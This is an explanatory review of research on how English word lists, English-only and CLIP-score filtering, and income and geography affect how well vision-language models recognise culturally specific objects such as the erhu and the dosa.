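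Berger and Ponti also tested Rosch's idea. In every language, most of the nouns came from the middle levels of WordNet, and very general or very specific words were rarer. That fits a preference for basic-level categories, although writers were partly following guidelines to prefer "young boy" to "young child" and "young child" to "person". Translation also limits the result because, as Berger and Ponti point out, a category without an English name may be translated as something broader. The word "huqin" in a Chinese caption might become "string instrument", making a precise description look vague. Lexical gaps, which might matter most for culturally specific objects, are therefore very hard to detect in both of these studies.

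### Where the photographs come from

Berger and Ponti also found that captions in all 31 languages mention more things in photographs from Japan than in photographs from English-speaking places, which supports Miyamoto and colleagues' view that the scenes themselves differ. Familiarity matters less, since speakers of most languages mention about as many things in pictures from home as in pictures from abroad, though Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai captions mention noticeably more in pictures from home.

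Thapliyal and colleagues used the location stored in each image file to decide which images counted as "home" for a language. They chose from Open Images, an existing collection, and aimed for 100 images per language from places where people speak it. They mostly succeeded, but all 100 images for Hindi come from elsewhere in the world because they had already used the suitable ones for Bengali and Telugu. Images from the right location can also lack variety. Berger and Ponti noticed that 17 of the 100 Ukrainian images show the same protest.

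The location also does not indicate whose view of the place a photograph represents. *Crossmodal-3600* illustrates Cusco Quechua with a picture of Machu Picchu, which is what a visitor to Peru would photograph. If much of the collection consists of landmarks, cars and street scenes that look alike everywhere, it will understate how much speakers differ in describing things that only some of them know.

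The dataset does include culturally specific images. Its sample picture for Telugu is titled "Garudan thookkam", the name of a temple ritual from Kerala in southern India. But the annotators' job was to describe what was visible, so a caption could get the top rating for describing the costume without mentioning the ritual. Most people in Kerala speak Malayalam, which isn't among the dataset's 36 languages, so the photograph has no caption in the language of the people most likely to know what it shows.

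## English word lists as categories for images

The people who built the first very large image collections started with a list of English words and searched for photographs to match, whereas the caption writers in these studies started with a photograph and chose words for it. The list largely determined which photographs entered the collection and what labels they could have. Developers have mostly stopped using purely English lists, but the tests they use still include the old categories, and many later models reused image encoders from that period.

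### ImageNet and WordNet

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to illustrate WordNet with photographs. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, that each stand for one concept. The synsets form a hierarchy in which "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". Deng and colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for each of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets. Their first version had 3.2 million pictures for 5,247 synsets in 12 branches of the hierarchy. One branch, musical instruments, had 164 synsets and about 110,000 pictures.

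To find candidate images, they sent each synset's words to several search engines. They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, which only partly corrects the English bias. Searching for the Chinese word for "violin" should find more violins photographed in China, but translation doesn't add any concepts, so an instrument without an English synset still has no query.

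Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the candidates. Given a definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, they marked the pictures that contained the object. A picture stayed if a convincing majority accepted it, and difficult categories such as "Burmese cat" required more votes than "cat". In a separate check of 80 synsets, 99.7% of the pictures were correct. That accuracy is high, but the check covered only existing categories, so it couldn't be used to find missing ones. Voting may also have narrowed the categories. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, point out that people from different cultures may disagree about a picture because they have different typical examples in mind, and a majority rule discards such pictures.

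Liu and colleagues also found that most of the 1,000 ImageNet concepts that became the standard test for image classifiers have Wikipedia pages in 30 languages or fewer. The concepts are often more specific than ordinary English. The label may be "Blenheim spaniel" where a person would write "dog", and ImageNet had 147 categories of dog in 2009. ImageNet has a label for the koto, a Japanese zither, but the English speakers whose labels Liu and colleagues examined just called it an "instrument". An English word list can therefore contain a foreign object's name even when English captions usually leave it out.

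### CLIP's half-million queries

CLIP's list of 500,000 queries was about a hundred times longer than ImageNet's first list of categories. Radford and colleagues took up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each query. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the list from its brief published description, estimating some of the cut-offs for inclusion. Their version has 86,654 WordNet synsets and, from the English Wikipedia, 251,465 single words, 100,646 word pairs and 61,235 article titles.

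They then searched a large crawl of the web for captions containing any of these entries. About half of the English captions matched, which left 1.6 billion image-caption pairs. Nearly a quarter of the list, 114,000 entries, matched no captions and so had no images, while 16,000 common entries accounted for about 95% of all matches.

The cap of 20,000 is meant to keep those common entries from crowding out the rest. In the rebuilt procedure, an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches keeps all its pairs. A more common entry keeps each of its pairs with a probability of 20,000 divided by its number of matches. "Photo" had 54 million matches, so a caption matching only that entry has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. A pair that matches several entries stays in the dataset if it is kept under any of them. If "erhu" is on the list and has fewer than 20,000 matches, the caption "photo of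 an erhu soloist" is certain to be kept, while "photo of a woman on a stage" has only the small chances that come from its common words.

The cap favours captions that name an unusual thing, which should help culturally specific objects as long as their captions use a word on the English list. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, balancing the entries this way also raised the trained model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 60.8% to 65.5%. I would be careful about applying that result to culturally specific objects, because ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet and CLIP's list includes all of WordNet, so a test on ImageNet cannot detect a concept that both lists leave out.

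### Concepts chosen by native speakers

Finding out what an English list leaves out requires starting from another language. Liu and colleagues did this for the MaRVL test, in Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. They gave five native speakers of each language 18 broad topics, such as food, clothing, sport and musical instruments, and asked for five to ten examples of each from their own culture. The examples had to be common things, not obscure folklore. Liu and colleagues ranked the concepts that at least two of the five speakers had named and kept the top five for each topic. Other native speakers then looked for photographs typical of life among speakers of the language.

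The English WordNet had no entry for 21.1% of the resulting concepts. The share was 30.2% for Tamil, 27.7% for Chinese, 21.1% for Turkish, 18.8% for Indonesian and 8.0% for Swahili. Missing concepts included the dosa, Turkish oil wrestling and the *siheyuan*, a Chinese house built around a courtyard. ImageNet could not have had a category for any of them, and its gaps were probably larger because it never illustrated all of WordNet. An English list therefore covers most of the everyday concepts that people named without any reference to English, but it leaves out a sizeable minority.

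In the test, a model receives two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true of them. One Tamil sentence, for example, states that more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull in one of the photographs. Each sentence is true of two pairs of photographs and false of two others, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. People scored 96% on average.

Liu and colleagues trained their models on NLVR2, an English test in the same format as MaRVL. *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024) explains that NLVR2's photographs came from Google Images searches based on ImageNet categories. Two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER, scored about 73% on NLVR2 but averaged 54.0% and 56.1% on MaRVL, not far above guessing.

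That drop reflects changes in both the language and the pictures. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects for Chinese by having people translate the MaRVL sentences into English and 250 of the NLVR2 sentences into Chinese.

| Photographs and sentences from | Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 (sample) | mUNITER | 72.2% | 56.2% |
| NLVR2 (sample) | xUNITER | 73.0% | 57.1% |
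| MaRVL (Chinese part) | mUNITER | 61.3% | 56.8% |
| MaRVL (Chinese part) | xUNITER | 64.4% | 55.0% |

Switching from NLVR2 photographs to photographs of Chinese concepts lowered the two models' scores by about 10 points when the sentences stayed in English. Switching from English to Chinese sentences lowered them by 16 points when the photographs still came from NLVR2. Making both changes lowered scores by less than the sum of these losses, probably because the change of language had already brought them close to 50%, leaving little room to fall further. The 16-point loss is unsurprising because both models had learned about images only from English captions and about other languages only from Wikipedia text. The 10-point loss is more relevant to culture, but it reflects every difference between the two datasets, including the style of the sentences.

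The pattern across languages does not fit well with the idea that concepts missing from WordNet caused that loss. When Liu and colleagues machine-translated all of MaRVL into English, seven models scored between 65.7% and 70.4% on Turkish and between 61.9% and 65.8% on Swahili, even though Turkish had the larger share of missing concepts. The Turkish sentences were shorter, which may have made them easier, and five languages are too few to settle the matter. A concept can also have a WordNet entry and still look unfamiliar. Speakers of all five languages chose basketball, for instance, but their photographs of it look quite different.

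These models were small by present standards, and their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The design, which varies language and pictures separately, is more useful today than the scores.

### A missing label and an unlearned word

An English list can cause trouble again after training, in zero-shot classification. CLIP turns the cosine similarity s_k between the picture and each candidate word k into a probability:

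p(k) = exp(t·s_k) / Σ_j exp(t·s_j)

The sum runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number t controls how strongly the formula exaggerates small differences. CLIP learns t during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because higher values made training unstable.

Here is what happens to the erhu photograph with t = 100 and some invented similarities:

| Similarity to the picture | Violin | Guitar | Erhu |
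|---|---|---|---|
| Violin 0.27, guitar 0.22 | 99.3% | 0.7% | not offered |
| The same, plus erhu at 0.30 | 4.7% | under 0.1% | 95.2% |
| The same, plus erhu at 0.24 | 94.6% | 0.6% | 4.7% |

When the only labels available are "violin" and "guitar", the model labels the picture "violin" at 99%. This figure means only that "violin" fits much better than "guitar", and the formula cannot express that neither fits. Adding "erhu" to the list fixes the error without further training, provided that the model has learned the word well enough for it to score 0.30.

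In the last row, "erhu" is on the list and the model still answers "violin", at about 95%. Perhaps it was trained on too few pictures captioned with the word "erhu" to place the word's embedding properly. CLIP does seem to favour common words, since *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that it gives higher similarity scores to more frequent words. A longer list would not fix this, but a more descriptive label might help, such as "a photo of an erhu, a type of musical instrument". Radford and colleagues found that adding the category in this way improved CLIP's accuracy on pets, food and aircraft.

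Radford and colleagues also found a case in which a missing label led to offensive errors. They used CLIP to classify 10,000 photographs of faces, and added labels such as "thief", "criminal" and "animal" to categories for race and gender. CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine into a crime-related or non-human category. CLIP could already recognise children, but the list had no label for them, and when Radford and colleagues added "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it hardly changed, from 16.3% to 15.0%.

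The best evidence on words a model has not learned comes from *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023), which keeps ImageNet's photographs and concepts but replaces the English labels with labels in 100 other languages. The labels come from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that links its entries to WordNet. Geigle and colleagues removed any label identical to its English equivalent, because a model could recognize it from its English training.

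One large multilingual version of CLIP scored 77.0% with English labels. It averaged 52.2% for the 16 languages with the most labels, 41.0% and 23.6% for the next two groups, and 13.8% for the 17 languages with the fewest. Those 17 languages should have been the easiest, since the model chose from at most 100 labels instead of 1,000. Some labels were wrong, but a check of seven languages found an average error rate of only 5.4%. The image embeddings were identical in every language, so nearly all the loss must come from the words.

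Babel-ImageNet can't measure missing categories, because every label translates an English concept. A model could get a perfect score in Tamil without having a category for the dosa.

### Word lists in 329 languages

If English lists cause some of these problems, lists in other languages ought to help. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of this idea, rebuilding CLIP's list from Wikipedia text in 329 languages and WordNets in 31. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, they used software to split the text into words.

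Chuang and colleagues kept a separate list for each language, since the same letters can mean different things. "Mit", for example, means "with" in German but more likely refers to a university in English. A program first identifies a caption's language and then matches the caption against that language's list. Each language also has its own cap on common entries. The cap that suits English would be too high for a language with few captions, where even the most common words might never reach it. So Chuang and colleagues set each cap at the level where about 6% of matches come from rarer entries, the same proportion as in English.

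They tested these choices one at a time on a small model. English captions with an English list gave 67.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Using captions in every language with the English list lowered accuracy to 66.9%. Merging the lists of all languages into one lowered it to 62.1%, and separating them under a single cap lowered it to 61.1%. Giving each language its own cap raised it to 64.7%.

Scores in other languages hardly changed during the last two steps, so sorting the lists seems mainly to have protected scores in English. Accuracy on Babel-ImageNet rose from 31.2% with the merged list to 31.5% with separate lists and caps. On CVQA, which asks questions about pictures from many countries, accuracy in local languages rose from 45.8% to 46.6%.

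Even so, the small model's English was still worse than it had been with English data alone. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model makes it worse at those it already handled. Chuang and colleagues found that it persisted in ViT-L/14, the largest size OpenAI used for CLIP, where worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8%. It disappeared in the next size up, ViT-H/14, but only with enough training. The table gives the results for ViT-H/14 as percentages. "Pairs seen" counts every time a pair came up in training, including repeats.

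| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | CVQA, English / local language | Dollar Street | GLDv2 | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4 | not reported | not reported | 37.2 | 52.8 | 93.4 |
| Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4 | 49.9 | 59.8 / 56.8 | 35.7 | 68.6 | 91.7 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 47.1 | 59.9 / 56.0 | 37.2 | 65.8 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 50.2 | 61.5 / 57.4 | 37.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 |

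English made up 44% of the worldwide data, so the model had to train on 29 billion pairs to cover as many English pairs as the English-only model. When Chuang and colleagues held the total at 13 billion, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.5%. Performance in English stopped dropping when the other languages were added to the English data instead of replacing part of it. That took a bigger model and more than twice as much training, which a developer with a fixed budget may not be able to afford.

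The geographic tests are more informative about culture. Dollar Street has photographs of objects in homes around the world, GLDv2 has landmarks, and GeoDE has common objects from several regions. Chuang and colleagues describe the change from English to worldwide data as significantly better across these tests, but the gains vary much more than that suggests. With 13 billion pairs in each case, landmarks improved by 13 points, GeoDE by less than one, and Dollar Street not at all on the model's first answer. Landmarks have proper names that local websites are likely to use and English ones may never mention. A stove or a toothbrush already has an ordinary English word, and if the model fails to recognize one in a poor household, adding languages doesn't seem to help much.

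The erhu is probably in between, because it has its own name but looks like better-known things. CVQA should be the most relevant test for objects like it. But Chuang and colleagues give no CVQA score for the English-only model, even on the English version of the questions, so there is no way to tell how much the wider lists contributed. They compare the full model with SigLIP 2, an encoder from Google, which scores 58.5% in English and 49.0% in local languages. However, 90% of SigLIP 2's training data is in English, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

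It is also unclear whether the 13-point gain on landmarks comes from new names for pictures already in the training data or from pictures that the English list had excluded. Separating the two would require training on the same worldwide photographs with and without the non-English words. The version with an English list and captions in every language comes fairly close to this test, but Chuang and colleagues report only its ImageNet score.

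Unlearned words are still a problem for the finished model. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested how often it could match each of 1,000 photographs from Crossmodal-3600 to its caption among all 1,000 captions. Its success rate averaged 78.1% across six widely used languages and 44.1% across Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, with Swahili at 22.1%.

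Han and colleagues then experimented on the text encoder, which processes a caption through 24 layers and collects its meaning at the final position. Three layers before the end, they replaced the values at that position with those from the English caption of the same photograph and let the encoder finish. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Values from a random English caption made accuracy far worse, so the improvement depended on the right content, not just on the use of English. French worked even better, at 78.7%.

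The photographs and their embeddings stayed the same throughout, so the image encoder had evidently captured enough to identify the pictures. The weakness was in how the text encoder handled Swahili. Han and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but mention the amount of data and the way the software splits words as possible causes. Their method also can't add cultural details that are missing from the English caption. If the caption mentions only "a woman playing an instrument", substituting it into another language can't identify the instrument as an erhu.

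### Models that write their own answers

Most people now use vision-language models as chat assistants, which write free-form answers instead of choosing from a list. I think this mostly solves the first fault of fixed categories, a missing label. An assistant can write "erhu" or "dosa" whether or not either word was ever an ImageNet category, and it can reply "I'm not sure", which the zero-shot formula doesn't allow.

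Language models still have the second fault. They also compute a score for each possible next piece of text and turn the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula. If training has linked bowed instruments on a stage far more strongly with "violin" than with "erhu", "violin" can still get the higher probability. The model can in principle produce any name, but it is more likely to produce some than others. An assistant can also give a more general answer, such as "a stringed instrument", much as the English speakers did with the koto.

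Assistants are also often given fixed lists to choose from. A developer who uses one to sort photographs for an archive will usually supply the categories, a multiple-choice test supplies the answers, and a user who asks, "Is this a violin or a cello?" supplies two options. Offering a choice can also help diagnose an error. If an assistant calls an erhu a violin when asked openly but reliably picks "erhu" when offered both words, it had enough information from the picture but did not produce the right word unprompted. If it still picks "violin", either it has not learned the word "erhu" or its image encoder does not separate the two instruments.

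The old word lists may also have their most lasting effect through the encoder. Chuang and colleagues note that CLIP-style encoders are a common component of models that write text. LLaVA used a frozen CLIP encoder, so it inherited the effects of which images the English queries had included or excluded. Developers who continue to train the encoder along with the language model can correct some of this, but only if their own data includes the photographs that the first collection missed.

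## English-only filtering and the images it removes

Photographs missing from a first collection may be plentiful on the web. Only about a third of the captions in a raw web crawl are in English, but many well-known training sets consist mostly or entirely of images with English captions because developers filter the crawl before training. The second premise of the argument, that training gives English words and images with English captions the most weight, is therefore true of many models. The cause of the misreadings is less clear. A filter that drops a Chinese caption also drops its photograph, so a model trained on the remaining pairs may lack the word 二胡, the erhu photographs on Chinese websites, or both.

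### Filtering by rule and by score

The simplest filter keeps an image-caption pair only if software detects that the caption is in English. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) lists CLIP and two Google models, ALIGN and SigLIP, among the influential systems whose developers used this filter.

Developers also commonly filter out captions that don't match their images, with no explicit rule about language. Much alt-text is useless for training because it contains only the word "blank" or was written to attract search engines. To remove it, developers use an existing CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and discard pairs that score below a threshold. LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million pairs, uses a threshold of 0.3. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing training sets, keeps the top 30% of its crawl, which corresponds to a threshold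 of 0.243 for one version of CLIP.

CLIP was trained on English captions, so it tends to give low scores to text in other languages, even when the text fits the picture well. Suppose the erhu photograph scores 0.30 with the caption "erhu soloist, Beijing" and 0.15 with the same words in Chinese (both numbers are invented). The English pair would pass DataComp's threshold and the Chinese pair would fail, although both captions are accurate.

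In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs and checked the language of 100,000 of them. Before filtering, 35.5% of the captions were in English. The filter kept 48% of the English pairs and 30% of all pairs, which implies that it kept only about 20% of the non-English pairs and that English rose to about 57% of what was left. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, perhaps because they resemble English. Languages that were rare in the crawl tended to lose the largest share of their pairs.

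The pass rates alone don't prove that CLIP misjudges other languages, because websites in some countries may have worse alt-text. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the advantage for Western countries shrank but sometimes remained. Much of the advantage, though not all of it, seems to depend on language.

Developers choose the filter threshold that gives the best results on standard tests such as ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's photographs come from North America and Western Europe, so a model's score drops little if the filter removes photographs from Lagos, and developers can easily miss the loss.

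In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used English captions from three large datasets to estimate where the pictures left after English-only filtering come from. They picked 20 common things, such as houses and flags, and used a language model to work out the country from any place name in the caption. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Spanish captions from one of the same datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. The exact shares are uncertain because the method works only when a caption names a place, and people may not name their own country when they write for their neighbours. Even so, removing Spanish captions clearly removes many pictures from South America.

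### Three training sets from one crawl

Pouget and colleagues tested what English-only filtering does to a model. They trained SigLIP models, which work like CLIP except that training treats each combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two match. They made three training sets from WebLI, Google's collection of web images:

- English only: pairs whose caption is in English.
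- Global: pairs in all languages, with minimal filtering.
- Translated global: the same images as the global set, with every non-English caption machine-translated into English.

They trained three models on each set, with different random seeds. All nine had the same architecture and processed 10 billion pairs, so differences in size or computing power cannot explain the results.

Three of the tests are geographic, and Chuang and colleagues also used them for MetaCLIP 2. Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of household items from 63 countries, along with each household's monthly income. Pouget and colleagues used the roughly 21,500 photographs whose topics match an ImageNet category. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, which people in six world regions took for the dataset. The landmarks test, part of the GLDv2 dataset, has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries,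 and the model has to choose the right English name for each. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | English only | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
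| Guessing the country, GeoDE | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Guessing the country, Dollar Street | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |

Landmark scores rose by 5.6 points with the translated set, the largest gain among the tests that involve naming something. English-only models sometimes confused a landmark with a similar one in an English-speaking country. For example, they labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica of Montreal.

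The other gains in naming are small. Translated global data added 1.4 points on Dollar Street, 1.0 on GeoDE and 1.7 on the concepts that native speakers chose for MaRVL. These gains are statistically significant. Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were 0.3 and 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. On MaRVL, the translated set helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but made little difference to the Swahili and Tamil ones.

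English-only models did better on ImageNet and on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. A developer who checked only those two tests would conclude that the English filter was a good idea.

The biggest differences appear in a test that uses only the image encoder. Pouget and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the encoder's embeddings of up to 25 photographs per country, then used it to predict the country of new ones. On GeoDE it was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only encoder and about 37% with either global encoder, so the image encoders themselves must differ. But a good score doesn't show that a model can name what is in a picture, because the classifier could recognize a country by its wall sockets even if the model mislabels the stove next to them.

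### Changing the data partway through

A developer can also train on one set first and then switch. The table below gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the combinations that Pouget and colleagues tried.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Translated global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
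| English, then translated global for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| English, then translated global for the last third | 49.2 | 68.4 |
| Equal parts, mixed throughout | 48.3 | 69.7 |

A model trained on global data first and English data last kept the full ImageNet score and still gained two points on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues recommend this order or a mixture of the two kinds of data. They also write that models trained on English first remain behind on the cultural tests even after switching to global data. The landmark scores support this only when the switch comes late. A model that switched to global data for the last third of training scored 49.2%, almost the same as one trained on global data throughout. Enough later training can apparently make up for missing landmark pictures, which would help developers who reuse an old English-trained encoder and keep training it.

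### Lost words or lost pictures

The global and translated sets contain the same photographs and differ only in caption language. The translated set gave the best results on all four cultural tests that use English labels, and the two sets were nearly equal in country guessing. If the English-only models did worse mainly because they lacked non-English words, translating those words into English should have removed the benefit of the global data. Much of the gain must therefore come from the pairs that the English filter removes, and probably from their pictures.

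Losing the original words may still do harm. The tests use English labels, so they can't measure whether a model knows the word 二胡, and they favor a model trained only on English text. Someone searching an archive in Persian would probably be better off with the untranslated global model.

The extra photographs also come with captions. A Persian caption translated as "Milad Tower" adds the tower's name to the training data, and a model needs both the name and the picture to label the tower correctly. Even the country-guessing results depend partly on captions, because the image encoder learned by matching pictures to text. The English-only set is also a subset of the global one, so training the English-only model on 10 billion pairs probably repeated more images. Some of the gain could come from having more distinct pictures, wherever they were from.

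Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, came closer to separating images from captions. They translated the captions of 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's crawl into English, then used a CLIP-style filtering model to score each pair with its original caption and again with the translation. Pairs originally captioned in English made up 58% of the top fifth when scored with the original captions and 43% when scored with the translations. About a third of the images in the top fifth also changed.

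They trained a small CLIP model on each selection. In the table, GeoDE accuracy is for the region where the model did worst, and all figures are percentages.

| Captions used to choose the photographs | Captions used in training | ImageNet | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals only | English originals | 28.3 | 66.6 |
| Originals in all languages | Originals | 31.6 | 68.8 |
| Originals in all languages | Translations | 30.4 | 66.8 |
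| Translations | Translations | 32.9 | 70.9 |
| Translations | Written by BLIP-2 | 28.3 | 69.6 |
| Originals and translations | Both | 33.6 | 72.5 |

Translating the captions of photographs already in the set lowered both scores. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to translation errors, since web captions are often strings of fragments or mix several languages. Using the translations to choose the photographs as well raised GeoDE accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Both training sets had the same number of pairs, and every caption was translated with the same software, so the gain came from selecting different pairs.

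To test whether the new photographs were enough alone, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the translated captions with ones from BLIP-2, an image-captioning model. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on GeoDE. They conclude that more diverse pictures may not be enough without the captions that came with them. They call the experiment exploratory, though, because BLIP-2 was trained on few multilingual examples and may describe unfamiliar pictures badly.

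The researchers didn't report a run that paired BLIP-2 captions with the photographs chosen by their original captions. That run would have shown how much BLIP-2's captions lower the scores when the pictures stay the same. Even with BLIP-2's captions, the newly chosen photographs gave slightly better GeoDE accuracy (69.6%) than the earlier selection with its original captions (68.8%). This suggests that the new pictures themselves help on a geographic test, while the captions matter more for ImageNet.

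English and non-English data differ in both their images and their captions. Simple classifiers that saw only a photograph correctly identified whether its caption was in English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how similar the English captions were to translated non-English ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.62, compared with about 0.96 for two samples from the same group.

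In this experiment, English-only data did worst even on ImageNet, the opposite of the result in *No Filter*. The difference is probably due to the amount of data. The best English-only set had 16 million pairs, so other languages supplied many more good examples, whereas Pouget and colleagues used a far larger crawl. When English pairs are scarce, filtering out other languages can reduce accuracy even on tests designed around English.

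In a comparison that kept the top 30% of image-text pairs, choosing pairs by their translated captions raised GeoDE accuracy by 4.2 points on average. Accuracy rose most on photographs from Africa, by 5.5 points, even though African languages made up only a small fraction of the training data. The training photographs that helped may have come mostly from other regions, if a small gas stove in Vietnam, for example, looks enough like one in Nigeria to help a model recognize both.

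### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

Removing a language filter gives a model more image-text pairs as well as different ones. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of quantity in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. Their dataset, WebLI-100B, has 100 billion pairs with no filter for language or quality. They also drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, so a model with the 10-billion subset went through it ten times. The table gives the accuracy of their largest model in percent.

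| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Landmarks | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| GeoDE | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Guessing the country, Dollar Street | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Guessing the country, GeoDE | 49.8 | 52.4 |

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference on the Western-oriented tests and a clearly significant one on the cultural tests. The cultural gains are consistent but large only for guessing the country. Training on ten times as many distinct pairs raised scores for naming landmarks and household objects by a little over a point, and for naming GeoDE's objects by almost nothing. As in *No Filter*, a model can become much better at identifying where a picture comes from but only slightly better at naming what is in it.

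It is also unclear how much of this carries over to chat assistants. Wang and colleagues attached encoders trained on each dataset to PaliGemma, a Google model that writes text, and found that more data did not consistently improve the results. Few of the tasks were specifically about culture, so the researchers could have missed a cultural benefit.

Quality filters had a clearer effect. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on 5 billion English pairs that had passed a CLIP filter with one trained on a random sample of 5 billion English pairs. The model trained on filtered data did better on Western-oriented tests and worse on cultural ones. At the end of training, it correctly guessed the country of a Dollar Street photograph 17.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other model. Since both sets were in English, the loss can't come from dropping other languages. The CLIP filter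 evidently removes geographically informative pictures even from English data, so a developer who stops filtering by language but keeps the CLIP filter will recover only some of what was lost.

A filter trained on multilingual data also lowered the cultural scores overall, so CLIP's English training doesn't fully explain the drop. Global data can still help after filtering, though. In a shorter training run, Pouget and colleagues applied a quality filter trained on global data to both of their sets, and translated global data still scored higher on landmarks than English-only data, 30.7% to 28.2%.

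Unfiltered data can still contain very little of some languages. English makes up 35.4% of WebLI-100B, while Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together make up 0.8%. Wang and colleagues repeated image-caption pairs in these seven languages until each language reached 1% of the training data. For a mid-sized model, average accuracy at matching images with captions rose from 25.0% to 29.9% in the seven languages and fell from 54.6% to 54.3% in the others.

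The effect on the cultural tests was much smaller. Average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.7% with 100 billion pairs and fell slightly, from 53.3% to 52.9%, with 10 billion. Repeating a Swahili pair exposes a model to the same words more often but adds no new photographs. The weak result is therefore consistent with performance on the cultural tests depending mainly on the pictures in the training data.

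### Geography and income

A model may also fail on a photograph from a poor household for reasons mostly unrelated to language. Pictures with English captions come disproportionately from rich countries, and Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's GDP and its share of the English-captioned data. An English-only filter may therefore look harmful partly because the pictures it keeps show richer places.

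Researchers knew about this problem before CLIP existed. In 2019, DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial image-recognition services and one public model on Dollar Street (*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*). Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with monthly incomes under $50 than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for photographs from the United States. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap in Nepal as food.

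DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes. Standard datasets had too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers had used English words to search for pictures. When DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and Hindi, the results were visibly different. The two causes are therefore hard to separate.

The same test, repeated on 2,221 photographs from India alone to separate income from location, still showed accuracy rising with income. Differences between countries can't explain this pattern, but the comparison doesn't fully rule out language, since better-off Indian households may be more likely to share photographs with English captions.

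Many of these failures involve objects with ordinary English names. The photographs in *GeoDE* (2023) show stoves with one or two burners in Africa and East Asia alongside four-burner stoves. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares how household objects look at different incomes and finds that nappies differ most in colour, shape and texture, and kitchen sinks in shape, pose and background. A model that has learned the word "stove" but was trained on few pictures of one-burner stoves needs more of those pictures, with captions in any language.

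Some of the income gap also comes from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels a thing by its function, so a pot that keeps food cool in a poor household may be labeled "refrigerator". A model that answers "pot" is marked wrong, although many people would give the same answer.

Dollar Street and GeoDE mostly contain things that exist almost everywhere, which makes them better tests of geography and income than of language. As with MetaCLIP 2, naming improved most on landmarks, which have names of their own. None of the three tests covers rituals or gestures.

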